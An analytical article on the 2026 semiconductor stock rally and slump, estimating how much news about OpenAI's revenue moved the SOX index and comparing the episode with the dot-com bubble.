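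The software companies Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow all closed higher on Tuesday, Wallstreetcn reported. Investors may have been taking profits, moving from expensive chip stocks into cheap software stocks, as Michael Burry had done the week before. Application software was trading at 23.4 times expected profits, its lowest since 2014, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. But software stocks were cheap because investors feared that AI would replace the software, so bad news about OpenAI was also a reason to buy them.

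### A rough division of the 3.6%

By a reasonable estimate, the Journal's April report accounts for a little over 2 percentage points of the SOX's 3.6% fall, but the uncertainty is large. The estimate excludes the part of the fall due to the wider market and the part that profit-taking would have caused without the article.

If the SOX has a beta of 2, close to those of Nvidia and AMD, the wider market accounts for 0.2 points of the fall when measured without chip stocks and 1.0 point when measured by the whole S&P 500. The first figure is better because the second counts Nvidia's own fall as part of the market's.

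The only basis for estimating the effect of profit-taking is Monday's abnormal return on the SOX, which was about −1.2%. The middle case assumes that profit-taking would have produced the same abnormal return on Tuesday without the report.

| Points off the SOX | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider market, including oil and interest rates | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Profit-taking without the article | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
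| Left for the April report | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Share of the fall | 39% | 61% | 94% |

The true share could be below the low case, because selling can speed up once a rally breaks, but Monday's prices show little sign of that. The SOX recovered half of its morning loss by the close, so buyers were returning before the article appeared.

In the middle case, the SOX would have lost about 1.4% on Tuesday without the article, which accounts for the other 2.2 points. The article would have caused a smaller fall in a calm market, because shareholders who had made almost 50% in four weeks were quicker to sell on bad news than they would have been in February. Some of those 2.2 points therefore depended on both the article and the rally, and can't be assigned to either one alone.

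Dan Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, said, "Any news that raises doubts about OpenAI or Anthropic will trigger selling," according to Wallstreetcn. His explanation fits the evidence better than Cramer's remark about a feather. Chip stocks had kept rising earlier in the month despite bad news about Iran and oil, so it probably mattered that this news was about demand for AI.

To separate the article's effect on chip stocks from the effect of the rally before it, analysts would need several similar reports about OpenAI, including some published when the stocks had not just risen sharply.

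## How far the chip rally resembled that of 1999 and 2000

Jim Cramer compared April 2026 with February 2000 because chip stocks had rarely risen so fast. In 2000 the SOX peaked only weeks later and then lost most of its value. Anyone who heard the comparison on 27 April and saw prices drop the next day had reason to ask whether a much longer fall had begun. The answer depends not only on one month's gain but also on how far prices had already climbed and whether profits and customers' finances were sounder than in 2000.

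### The two rises in the SOX

The SOX rose from 183 in late 1998 to 1,362 in March 2000, then fell to 209 by late 2002, according to StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher*. The recent rally took the index from 3,388 in April 2025, after new US tariffs had pushed it down, to 10,514 on 24 April 2026.

rise from 1998 to 2000: 1,362 ÷ 183 = 7.4 times

fall from 2000 to 2002: 1 − 209 ÷ 1,362 = 85%

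rise from 2025 to 2026: 10,514 ÷ 3,388 = 3.1 times

The earlier rise lasted about a year and a half, against a little over a year for the recent one, and was faster, at about 12% a month against 9%. Both calculations start from a low, which makes the rises look larger than they would from an ordinary day. Moneywise gives a peak in the 1,100s and a low of 238, probably because it used month-end values. On those figures the crash was still nearly 80%.

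The SOX later reached a record close of 12,081 in mid-May, which AJ Bell's *SOX index pauses for breath ahead of Nvidia results after massive surge* put at nine times the 2000 peak. That is a rise of less than 9% a year over 26 years, before dividends, so the multiple is less alarming than it sounds.

The SOX gained more than 40% in April, according to an article by Jared Blikre of Yahoo Finance reproduced in Pension Pulse's *Stocks Knock it out of the Park in April* (2026). It was up 32% for the month after the fall on Tuesday 28 April, so it must have gained about 6% in the last two trading days. It therefore ended April above its close of 24 April, before the losses of Monday and Tuesday.

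Cramer's claim that only February 2000 was better holds up as far as anyone can check it. Blikre also called April the SOX's best month since February 2000, but for 1994 to 1999 the claim rests on Cramer's own data.

The ranking is a poor guide to what comes next, though. AMD had its best month since January 2001, when the SOX was ten months into its collapse. A large technology stock fund had its best month since October 2002, around the time the SOX hit bottom. Very large monthly gains are a sign of violent swings in either direction, and have come just before a peak, in the middle of a crash and at the start of a recovery.

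### Distance from the trend

StockCharts put the SOX 48% above its 200-day average on 24 April. In March 2000, the index was more than 100% above its 200-day average. An index rising at a steady 12% a month would be only a little over 60% above, so the dot-com rise must have accelerated beyond that pace near its end.

The gap widened in early May, and by the 8th SOXX was 62% above its average, according to Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026). That gap was extreme but still well below the 2000 level.

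The SOX's RSI, calculated from weekly prices, reached 85.5 on 8 May, its highest since March 2000, according to CNA's *Sizzling semiconductor trade at risk of cooling*. The RSI depends only on the ratio of gains to losses, so doubling every gain and loss would leave it unchanged. The high reading therefore means that gains outweighed losses about as heavily as in 2000, but the index's distance from its average shows that those gains added up to less than they did then.

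The recent rise looks more extreme when measured over a longer period. Primary Ignition's *SMH Stock Just Hit Levels Wall Street Hasn't Seen in 25 Years* (2026) reported that the VanEck fund SMH was about 150% above its average of the last 200 weeks (nearly four years), compared with 100% to 108% at earlier peaks. The fund did not exist in March 2000, so those earlier peaks do not include the one most relevant here.

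### Valuations and profits

Around 20 May, chip stocks traded at 50.4 times their profits of the previous 12 months, according to HB Wealth's *Is a Bubble Set to Burst in Semis Depends on Earnings Hype* (2026). The ratio had just reached a level exceeded only in the dot-com era. It would not have risen if profits had grown as fast as share prices.

The price looked far more ordinary against expected profits. The SOX traded at 26.6 times forward earnings at the end of the April rally, and forecast growth explains nearly all of the difference between that multiple and the one based on past earnings. In mid-May, analysts expected profits at the chip companies in the S&P 500 to rise by about 95% in 2026, CNA reported. A share price of 50.4 times last year's profit is about 26 times the new profit if profit grows by 95%.

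Analysts had also been raising these forecasts. On 1 January they expected growth of 62%, so their estimate of 2026 profits had risen by about 20% in under five months (1.95 ÷ 1.62). At an unchanged price-to-earnings ratio, that alone would justify a 20% rise in share prices. StockCharts noted that even after the April rally, the SOX's price-to-earnings ratio was 30% below its high of late 2025. Investors were paying less for each dollar of profit than six months before, which is evidence against the idea that share prices had simply risen without a matching rise in expected profits.

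Sales tell a less comforting story. HB Wealth calculated that chip stocks had passed their previous record of 17.6 times trailing sales, set in October 2025. Compared with the S&P 500, their premium on this measure had been above its 2000 peak since late 2025. So chip stocks were cheaper than in 2000 by one common yardstick and more expensive by another. The two are connected through the net margin, the share of revenue that a company keeps as profit after all costs and tax:

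price-to-earnings ratio = price-to-sales ratio ÷ net margin

CNA's *Chipmakers' AI boom is ignoring history* (2026) put chip companies' net margin at about 44%. HB Wealth put the price of their shares at 11.1 times expected sales, which at that margin is about 25 times profits (11.1 ÷ 0.44). If the margin halved to 22%, the same share price would be about 50 times profits, and chip stocks would look much more like they did in 2000.

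Much then depends on whether the margin lasts, and past margins have not. High margins lead companies to build new factories, and the added supply lowers prices. According to the CNA commentary, margins widened for years as smartphones spread and then narrowed. They widened again during the pandemic, until a glut arrived in 2022.

Optimists reply that a chip factory takes two or three years to build and that only three companies make most of the specialised memory used with AI processors. These are fair reasons to expect high profits for a few years, but at a share price of 25 times annual profit, three years of profits repay only about an eighth of the price. EconoTimes' *Chip Valuations Hit Multiyear Lows as Goldman Flags a Possible 2027 Peak* (2026) reports that by early November investors would pay only about 12 times expected profits, which suggests that many had stopped believing the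 forecasts.

Today's chipmakers are also better compared with the chipmakers of 2000, some of which were very profitable, than with that year's worthless internet companies. Intel was one of the profitable chipmakers, and its shares did not pass their 2000 peak until 24 April 2026. Real Investment Advice gives the similar case of Cisco, which makes network equipment. Its revenue nearly quintupled after March 2000, but investors had already paid so much for future growth that the shares did not regain their peak until 10 December 2025.

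### Who paid for the equipment

Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telecoms companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The lenders recorded the sales at once. When the borrowers ran out of money, the lenders lost future orders and much of what they had lent, and they needed fewer chips.

Nvidia's investments in its customers work in a partly similar way. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before other costs. But it has $3 billion less cash than before, and holds shares in the customer instead. If those shares become worthless, the chipmaker will have received nothing for its chips.

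The resemblance is real, but Nvidia's investments differ in two important ways. Nvidia buys shares in its customers, who never have to repay the money, so its investments cannot push a struggling customer into default as a loan can. The investments are also small compared with the whole market. The $30 billion that Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI is about 4% of the maximum of $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. These four are among the most profitable companies in the world, whereas many of the telecoms companies of 2000 relied on borrowed money. However, some of the $725 billion was for serving OpenAI and Anthropic, and El Cronista's *La fiebre de la IA* described both as still losing money.

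Customers with plenty of cash could also choose to buy fewer chips. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs said in the CNA commentary that shareholders of the big technology companies might welcome a cut in AI spending because it would leave more cash for them, but that chip stocks would suffer. In 2026 a cut by solvent customers was a more likely danger than the bankruptcies that suppliers had to fear in 2000. It would probably hurt suppliers less, but could happen just as quickly.

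### What has followed steep rises

A comparison with a single earlier episode has limited value. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that "bubble" is an empty word unless someone can show that steep price rises predict falls. To test this, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, collected every case since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry at least doubled in two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier falls, and found 40 cases.

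They counted a crash when an industry's shares fell by 40% or more from a high at any point in the next two years. By this definition 21 of the 40 industries crashed and 19 did not. They then varied the size of the initial rise, and repeated the test with foreign shares from 1985 on:

| Two-year gain, both in total and beyond the market | Share that crashed, US industries | Share that crashed, foreign sectors |
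|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After the 40 US cases, shares gained 7% on average in the first year and nothing over two years, about the same as the wider market. The crashes and the continued rises cancelled out. Industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, and the others gained 46%:

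(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) ÷ 40 = about 0%

In the two years to 24 April, the SOX rose about 124%, from roughly 4,700, and the S&P 500 rose about 40%, from about 5,100. The difference of a little over 80 percentage points was between the first two thresholds. The SOX's tripling since April 2025 overstates the rise by this test, because part of it only made up for the earlier fall. Based on the US figures, the chance of a crash within two years was between 20% and 53%, and it moved towards the upper end as prices climbed further in May.

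Greenwood and colleagues also looked for signs that a price rise would end in a crash. Crashes were more common when volatility had increased, when companies had issued many new shares, when the rise had sped up towards the end and when the youngest companies had gained most. April's rally clearly fits the pattern of late acceleration. It fits the last sign less well, because old companies such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Micron were among the biggest winners. Fast sales growth, which defenders of the rally mention most, did not help predict which US industries would escape a crash, though it helped somewhat in the foreign data.

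These crash rates are less reliable than they look because the 40 cases are not independent. Four are different technology industries in the late 1990s, and several others belong to the boom of 1929. Since the study's 53% already partly reflects the dot-com crash, anyone who adds it to a direct comparison with 2000 is counting the same event twice.

MarketWatch counted 34 readings of the SOX's RSI above 80 and found that the index gained an average of 22% over the following 12 months. Both this result and the earlier one can be true, although they seem to support opposite conclusions.

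The two counts begin from different events. A 14-day RSI can rise above 80 after only a few weeks of strong gains, and many such weeks come early in a rise, long before an industry's stocks have doubled. One long rally can also produce several readings above 80, all but the last followed by further gains.

The larger reason is timing. In the 21 US cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. In 12 of them, the crash began more than three months after the industry qualified. Those 12 returned an average of 22% over the first year, the same as in MarketWatch's count. An investor could therefore have earned the average gain and still been heading for a 40% loss.

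Paul Ciana of Bank of America used a stricter signal, a weekly RSI above 80 for two weeks in a row. According to Primary Ignition, he found seven earlier episodes, beginning with 1995, and an average fall of 44% from the eventual peak. The fall after 2000 was 85%, but even without it, the average was about 37%. The peak may come long after the signal, though. If a share doubles after the signal and then falls by 44%, someone who bought at the signal is still 12% ahead.

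### The case against the comparison

James DePorre, who traded through the dot-com bubble, rejected the comparison in early May. In *I Traded the Dot-Com Bubble and This AI Frenzy Is Different*, DePorre (2026) pointed out that the companies leading the new rally had earnings and orders for years ahead, and that Micron had already sold all the specialised AI memory it could make in 2026. The money was going into data centres, factories and power plants, whereas in 1999 much of it had gone into websites with no way to make a profit. DePorre recalled that Cramer had written at the time about the "Winners of the New World", none of which lasted long.

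Chip companies' order books were good evidence that they would do well in 2026, but weaker evidence for later years, partly because some of the largest orders, such as OpenAI's from AMD, were mostly not binding.

DePorre also argued that investors were warier than in 1999, when people quit their jobs to trade shares and could not imagine a fall. In DePorre's view, the buyers of 2026 knew that prices were stretched and planned to sell at the first sign of weakness, so any correction would probably be slow and mild. A fast, steep fall seems at least as likely, because such owners would all try to sell at the same time. Primary Ignition reported that a record 73% of fund managers in Bank of America's May survey named chip stocks as the most crowded trade.

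Some of those who drew the comparison overstated it too. Real Investment Advice argued that every parabolic rise in chip stocks in modern memory had ended the same way, citing Cisco, oil, silver and a technology fund that peaked in 2021. People remember these cases because they ended badly. When Greenwood and colleagues identified steep rises first and then checked the outcomes, they found that almost half did not crash within two years. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

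Real Investment Advice also claimed that the companies with the worst businesses were leading the rally. Its evidence was that Micron had risen by nearly 1,000% since April 2025 and AMD by about 450%, while Nvidia had risen by only 140%. Micron is a bad example, because its profits were rising sharply too.

The likeness to 2000 was therefore strongest in the speed of the last few weeks and in the price investors paid for each dollar of sales. It was weakest in the size of the whole rise and the strength of the largest customers, and the comparison of profits could go either way, depending on margins. That supports a fear of large losses better than a fear of losses on the scale of 2000 to 2002, as a simple calculation shows:

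share price = profit per share × price-to-earnings ratio

If profits were 20% lower than analysts expected and investors would pay only 20 times profits instead of 26.6, the SOX would lose about 40%. That would be a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition, but it would not take anything very unusual. To lose 85%, which would have taken the index from 10,514 to about 1,600, profits would have to be 70% below expectations and the price-to-earnings ratio would have to halve.

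## Chip stocks from May to December 2026

Chip stocks made up their April losses within two days. On Thursday 30 April the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,209.01 and the Nasdaq Composite at a record 24,892.31, according to CNA's *S&P 500 and Nasdaq end at records, logging best month since 2020* (2026). The SOX ended the month above its close of 24 April. Alphabet rose 10% and Meta fell 8.6% after announcing their spending the evening before. Nvidia fell 4.6%, nearly three times its loss on the 28th after the Journal's report.

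### The rise to the June record

The SOX had closed at 10,035.58 on 28 April (정, 2026, *미국 증시, 기술주 약세에 혼조 마감…나스닥 0.9%↓ 반도체주 낙폭 확대*). It passed 12,000 in mid-May and rose 5.5% to another record on 26 May (송, *마이크론 하루 만에 19% 폭등”…나스닥·S&P500 또 사상 최고치*). Micron gained 19.3% that day, after the Swiss bank UBS raised its price target for the stock from $535 to $1,625, and Micron's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Nvidia fell 0.2%. By then the rally depended more on makers of memory chips, which were scarce and expensive, than on Nvidia.

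The first sharp fall came on Friday 5 June, when the SOX lost 10.3%, its largest one-day loss since March 2020. Daily Tribune's *AI chip crash wipes out $1.3T* (2026) gave losses of about 6% for Nvidia, nearly 11% for AMD, 13% for Micron and 17% for Marvell. Broadcom had reported weaker demand for its custom AI chips than investors had hoped, and its shares fell nearly 20% in two days. Strong US jobs figures had also made investors expect higher interest rates. The SOX was still up 73% for the year, which puts its close at about 12,250.

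Selling grew heavier in the afternoon of 5 June, whereas buyers had returned in the afternoon of 28 April. The SOX was down almost 8.5% in the afternoon, according to CNA's *Chip selloff erases over $1 trillion in stock market value*, and lost nearly two percentage points more by the close. Dennis Dick, a trader at Triple D Trading, said that "blindly buying the dip" had been making people money, "but that ended today".

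On Monday 8 June the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) was up 7% during trading, with Intel up 12.7% and Micron 10.4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至7% 美光、英特尔均涨超10%* (2026). On 22 June the index closed at 14,634.72, a record that still stood in early December.

### From June to the Nasdaq's October record

The fall from that record began within days. Investors questioned how soon spending on data centres would turn into profit, and many sold after the steep rise. Micron interrupted the decline on 25 June with a forecast well above expectations and $22 billion of customer commitments. Its shares rose more than 17% that day, but the SOX rose only 1.9% and Nvidia fell 2.3%, according to Khaleej Times' *Global chip stocks jump as blowout Micron results reignite AI rally* (2026).

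The next day the SOX lost 737 points, about 5%, after a report that OpenAI might delay its share listing until 2027. 三立新聞網's *美股四大指數收黑！費城半導體狂瀉737點* (2026) also mentioned that SpaceX's shares had performed poorly since their listing. A later listing would leave OpenAI with less money for computing, so the news raised the same doubt as the April report on its revenue: whether OpenAI could pay for the computing it planned.

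The SOX lost 7.9% that week, its worst since April 2025. Even so, with one trading day left in June, it was up 81% for the quarter, which would be its best on record, according to Mint's *AI-fuelled chip stock rally hits speed bump despite record quarterly gains* (2026).

By mid-July the SOX was more than 20% below its record. On 28 July it lost another 4.5% and closed at 11,035.68, while the Dow rose 1% and the S&P 500 0.2%. Investors were moving money from chip companies into health care and consumer goods. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that the large cloud companies' planned spending was growing faster than their expected cash flow, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／標普500小漲 美光慘摔費半大跌逾4% 資金輪動至非科技股* (2026). The April worry about OpenAI had broadened into a worry that even rich customers would eventually have to borrow, and that interest rates were likely to rise.

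Prices recovered in August and slipped again in September. The SOX touched 12,543.52 during trading on 13 August and 11,250.38 on 15 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨1%* (2026).

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October. Nvidia closed at a record $230.48 the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*, but the SOX did not regain its June peak. In April, by contrast, Nvidia had lagged behind other chip stocks for much of the rally.

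### The losses of October and November

The table gives closing levels from the June record onwards.

| | SOX close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | – |
| 28 July | 11,035.68 | 24.6% |
| 29 October | 11,518.20 | 21.3% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | 30.7% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | 42.5% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | 31.7% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | 36.0% |

Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) is the source for the record and the closes of 13 November and early December. The 29 October figure comes from AskTraders, and the 20 November figure comes from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

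On 29 October Alphabet had its worst day in more than 20 years and pulled the S&P 500 down, although four in five companies in the index rose, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) lost 1.4%. 신 (2026), in *미국 AI칩 투매…필라델피아 반도체 지수 1.42% 하락*, attributed the fall to the burden of AI spending and worries about the big technology companies' results.

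The SOX had its largest loss of the period on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. The index closed 12.25% lower, according to Ehsan, so the 11.2% loss that The Korea Times reported was measured before the close.

On Friday 20 November the SOX fell 10.7%, bringing its loss for the week to 17.1%, its worst week since the one that ended on 21 September 2001. All 30 members lost at least 5% that day. The companies in the index lost $2.3 trillion of market value over the week, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI泡沫爆了嗎？恐慌氣氛瀰漫 費城半導體指數本周殺盤25年來最慘* (2026).

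Reports that week focused on Nvidia's troubles and on chip exports. Nvidia was looking for a permanent successor to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and faced several US government investigations. Its market value had dropped to $3.03 trillion, below Alphabet's for the first time in two years. The government had also imposed new limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. AMD's shares fell 13% on the Friday on suspicions that its chips had been shipped to China, which the company denied. Some investors had hoped that Anthropic's recent public share sale would restore confidence, but its shares fell 8.5% that day, to just above their offer price.

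Huang then returned as chief executive, and the SOX rose 14.0% in response on Monday 23 November. It fell 7.9% on Tuesday and 1.4% on Wednesday, losing about three-quarters of Monday's gain. According to AskTraders, Charlie McElligott of the Japanese bank Nomura argued that Huang's return had done nothing to ease tighter financial conditions.

Doubts about AI spending appear in nearly all the accounts from June onwards, while the other causes mattered for shorter periods. Bond yields probably did most harm between spring and early October. The ten-year US government yield rose from 4.49% on 26 May to 5.23% on 8 October, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive and future profits less valuable. By 4 December the yield had fallen to 5.01%, but the SOX was far lower than in October, so yields explain little of November's losses. The elections explain one very bad day. The trouble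 over Nvidia's leadership clearly mattered in late November, as the 14% jump shows, but the SOX was already 31% below its record a week before the worst of it.

Chip sales were still growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier, and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. Marvell's revenue rose 52%. Chip stocks nevertheless fell by at least 40% from a high, which meets Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash. Investors were paying much less for each dollar of expected profit, even though profits had not yet fallen.

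### Three falls on news of OpenAI's revenue

News about OpenAI's revenue pushed down chip stocks on 28 April, 8 October and 4 December. The October news was the hardest to interpret, because much of it concerned how the revenue was counted.

The Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was just under $50 billion at the end of September. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually like this:

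annualised revenue = revenue in the latest month × 12

In late September several outlets had put the figure at nearly $70 billion. That estimate added revenue from OpenAI's partners, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip, Cloud Stocks Edge Up Overnight*, because investors wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves them out. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company passes $20 on to OpenAI, the sale counts as $100 gross but $20 net. Either way, the customer has spent the same amount on AI and the work needs the same number of chips.

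Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, called the reaction "overblown", and Jim Cramer was also dismissive. Newman saw no reason why OpenAI could not reach $70 billion to $90 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI itself expected at least $70 billion by then, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI sorgt für Unruhe bei Aktien von Intel, Marvell, Micron, Arm* (2026). The same article noted that TSMC had just reported quarterly revenue 50% higher than a year before, more than analysts had expected.

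Worse news came late on Thursday 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue. This was almost 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. Revenue had hardly grown for two months, and reaching $70 billion by the end of December would have required 40% growth in one month.

The Journal reported that much of the stall came from a slow start for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that business customers' annualised spending had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. But the third quarter ended in September, and the Journal's report covered the next two months.

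| | 28 April | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | OpenAI missed targets for users and revenue | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion, not $70 billion | Still about $50 billion, almost 20% below target |
| Nvidia | −1.6% | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −3.4% | −3.9% | −8.0% |
| SOX | −3.6% | −3.4% | −6.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Earlier trend | SOX up 37% since the end of March | Nvidia at a record two days before, SOX below its June peak | SOX 32% below its record, but up 19% in eight trading days |
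| Other news | Oil above $110, Federal Reserve meeting, big technology results due | Oil up 4%, bond yields at their highest in decades before easing | Nvidia's late filing, weak jobs figures, warnings about encryption |

The *Stocktwits AI Roundup* and Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers* report the October moves. Ehsan reports the December losses of AMD and the SOX, and 聯合新聞網's *費半4日重摔6.4%衝擊AI股信心 本周聚焦Fed決策、財報和通膨* reports Nvidia's.

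### Nvidia's late filing

On the morning of 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the US securities regulator. The board confirmed the delay and attributed it to a material weakness in the company's financial controls, a flaw that could let an important error in the accounts go unnoticed. The day before, senators from both parties had questioned Huang for about three hours about Nvidia's security measures and his leadership.

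Reuters treated the filing as the main story. Its report on the market close, carried by The Straits Times as *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), mentioned OpenAI only after Nvidia and the economic data. Several facts suggest that OpenAI deserved more of the blame for the fall in chip stocks as a group.

Asian investors reacted to the OpenAI report before they could have known about the filing. In Tokyo, SoftBank was up 15% before closing down 7%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, each lost more than 6%. Futures on the Nasdaq 100, which trade while the US exchanges are closed, dropped 2.6%. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, ended the US trading day down 2.4%, about as much as the futures had indicated.

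Huang's testimony was not new information by then either. He gave it on Thursday, when the SOX closed 3.9% higher.

AMD and Broadcom offer another check, since neither had a late filing. AMD lost 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, the same as Nvidia. In April Nvidia had lost about half as much as AMD, and in October about three-quarters as much. If one of those ratios had held in December, Nvidia would have lost between 3.8% and 6.0%. Its own troubles would then account for the remaining 1.8 to 4.0 points. Nvidia made up 6.2% of SOXX, so the direct effect on that fund was small:

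6.2% × 4.0 points = 0.25 points, out of a total loss of 6.6%

The true effect may have been larger. Doubts about the biggest chip company's accounts can spread to other companies, especially when investors are relying on reported sales for reassurance about demand. Broadcom was also due to publish results five days later, and its shares had fallen 13% after its previous report, which was reason enough for some owners to sell.

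Interest rates do not explain December's fall well. US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, and traders then bet on fewer rate increases in 2027. At 10:01 on the morning of the fall, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) was down about 6%, but six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were rising, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street*.

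### What October and December add to the April dispute

The SOX lost 6.4% in December on news of OpenAI's revenue, even though it was almost a third below its record. A month earlier, investors had been paying only about 12 times expected profits for chip stocks, less than half the ratio in April. If stretched prices alone had explained the April fall, the December news should have done little harm, because prices had since come down.

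The theory's defenders can fairly reply that the SOX had risen 19% in the eight trading days before the December report, so many owners had quick profits to protect, as in April. Business Standard noted that investors had just begun moving money back into AI stocks because they looked cheap. But this reply changes the theory so that it requires only a fast recent rise, not high prices, and a market that swings as widely as this one did in November will nearly always have had such a rise.

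The SOX's 6.4% fall in December was close to normal for the time, since the index moved by more than 5% a day on average, up or down, from 23 November to 3 December. The 3.6% loss in April stood out more because it followed 18 gains and a loss of only 1%.

The SOX lost almost exactly as much in October as in April, even though the Financial Times report contained little bad news about demand. That is hard to reconcile with the opposite view, that investors were calmly working out how many chips OpenAI could afford. Some investors were probably reacting to the headline. Others may have reasoned that OpenAI pays for its computing out of net revenue, whatever its partners collect, so $50 billion was the figure that mattered. Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak gave Bloomberg another reason, that investors doubted how long the spending could last while borrowing costs were rising, according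 to NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights*.

Oracle, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell on all three days. It lost about 4% in April and more than 5% in October, and on 4 December it dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. Oracle had not shared in the chip rally, so profit-taking cannot explain why it fell each time on the same kind of news. These repeated falls strengthen the case that the April report had an effect separate from profit-taking.

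OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled in six months, from $24 billion in late March to about $50 billion at the end of September. That was twice as fast as the company needed to pay for its computing plans. People who sold chip stocks on 28 April because they expected OpenAI's growth to falter were wrong about its growth in that period.

OpenAI's growth then faltered, with revenue flat for two months. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would take in $200 billion, little more than a quarter of the roughly $750 billion it had committed to computing. Two months were too few to show that revenue would stay flat for four years, but lenders and shareholders had started to ask for better terms. OpenAI had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and accepted a lower valuation, Mint reported. Peter Boockvar of One Point BFG Wealth Partners said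 that OpenAI had become too big to fail when it came to financing data centres, according to 世界新聞網's *傳OpenAI成長不如預期 費半重挫5% 1壞消息讓輝達跌更深*.

Three episodes are a small sample, and they are easy to remember because prices fell. The SOX lost 2.6% the day after news of OpenAI's smaller fundraising target appeared on Tuesday 1 December, but by Thursday's close it was above Tuesday's level. The year's largest falls in chip stocks, on 5 June and on 5, 20 and 24 November, all had other causes.

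The fall of 5 June is the best evidence for Cramer's side. The SOX had by then risen about another 36% from its 28 April close, and one supplier's disappointing report and good news about jobs were enough to cut it by more than 10%. High prices probably made that loss much larger than it would have been in March. But the SOX had kept rising for five weeks after an analyst, a famous investor and a television host all called it overstretched, so high prices did not make chip stocks fall at the first warning.

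### What a holder of the SOX gained and lost

Someone who owned the stocks in the SOX at the close on 28 April, after the fall, had a large gain by the June record and a small loss by December:

gain at the record: 14,634.72 ÷ 10,035.58 − 1 = 45.8%

result on 4 December: 9,362.48 ÷ 10,035.58 − 1 = −6.7%

Excluding dividends, $10,000 invested in the SOX just after the April report would have grown to about $14,580 in eight weeks, then shrunk to about $9,330 by 4 December. The same sum in the S&P 500 would have been worth about $10,220 by then. An investor who bought the SOX a day earlier, just before the report, would have lost 10.0% by 4 December.

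Nvidia's shareholders did much worse. The stock closed at $213.07 on 28 April and at $138.81 on 4 December, a loss of 35%. Its October record was only 8% above its April price, so shareholders missed most of the rally and then lost more than most in the slump.

Michael Burry's bet against SOXX, made through puts with a strike price of $330, had not reached its target either. The fund closed at $137.60 on 4 December, compared with $455 in April, but it must have split each of its shares into three, because the SOX had lost only 10% over the same period. Without the split, it would have closed at about $413, and it would have to fall another 20% by January for the puts to pay anything at expiry. Burry could still have made money by selling them during the panic of 20 November, when SOXX was nearer to the strike price.
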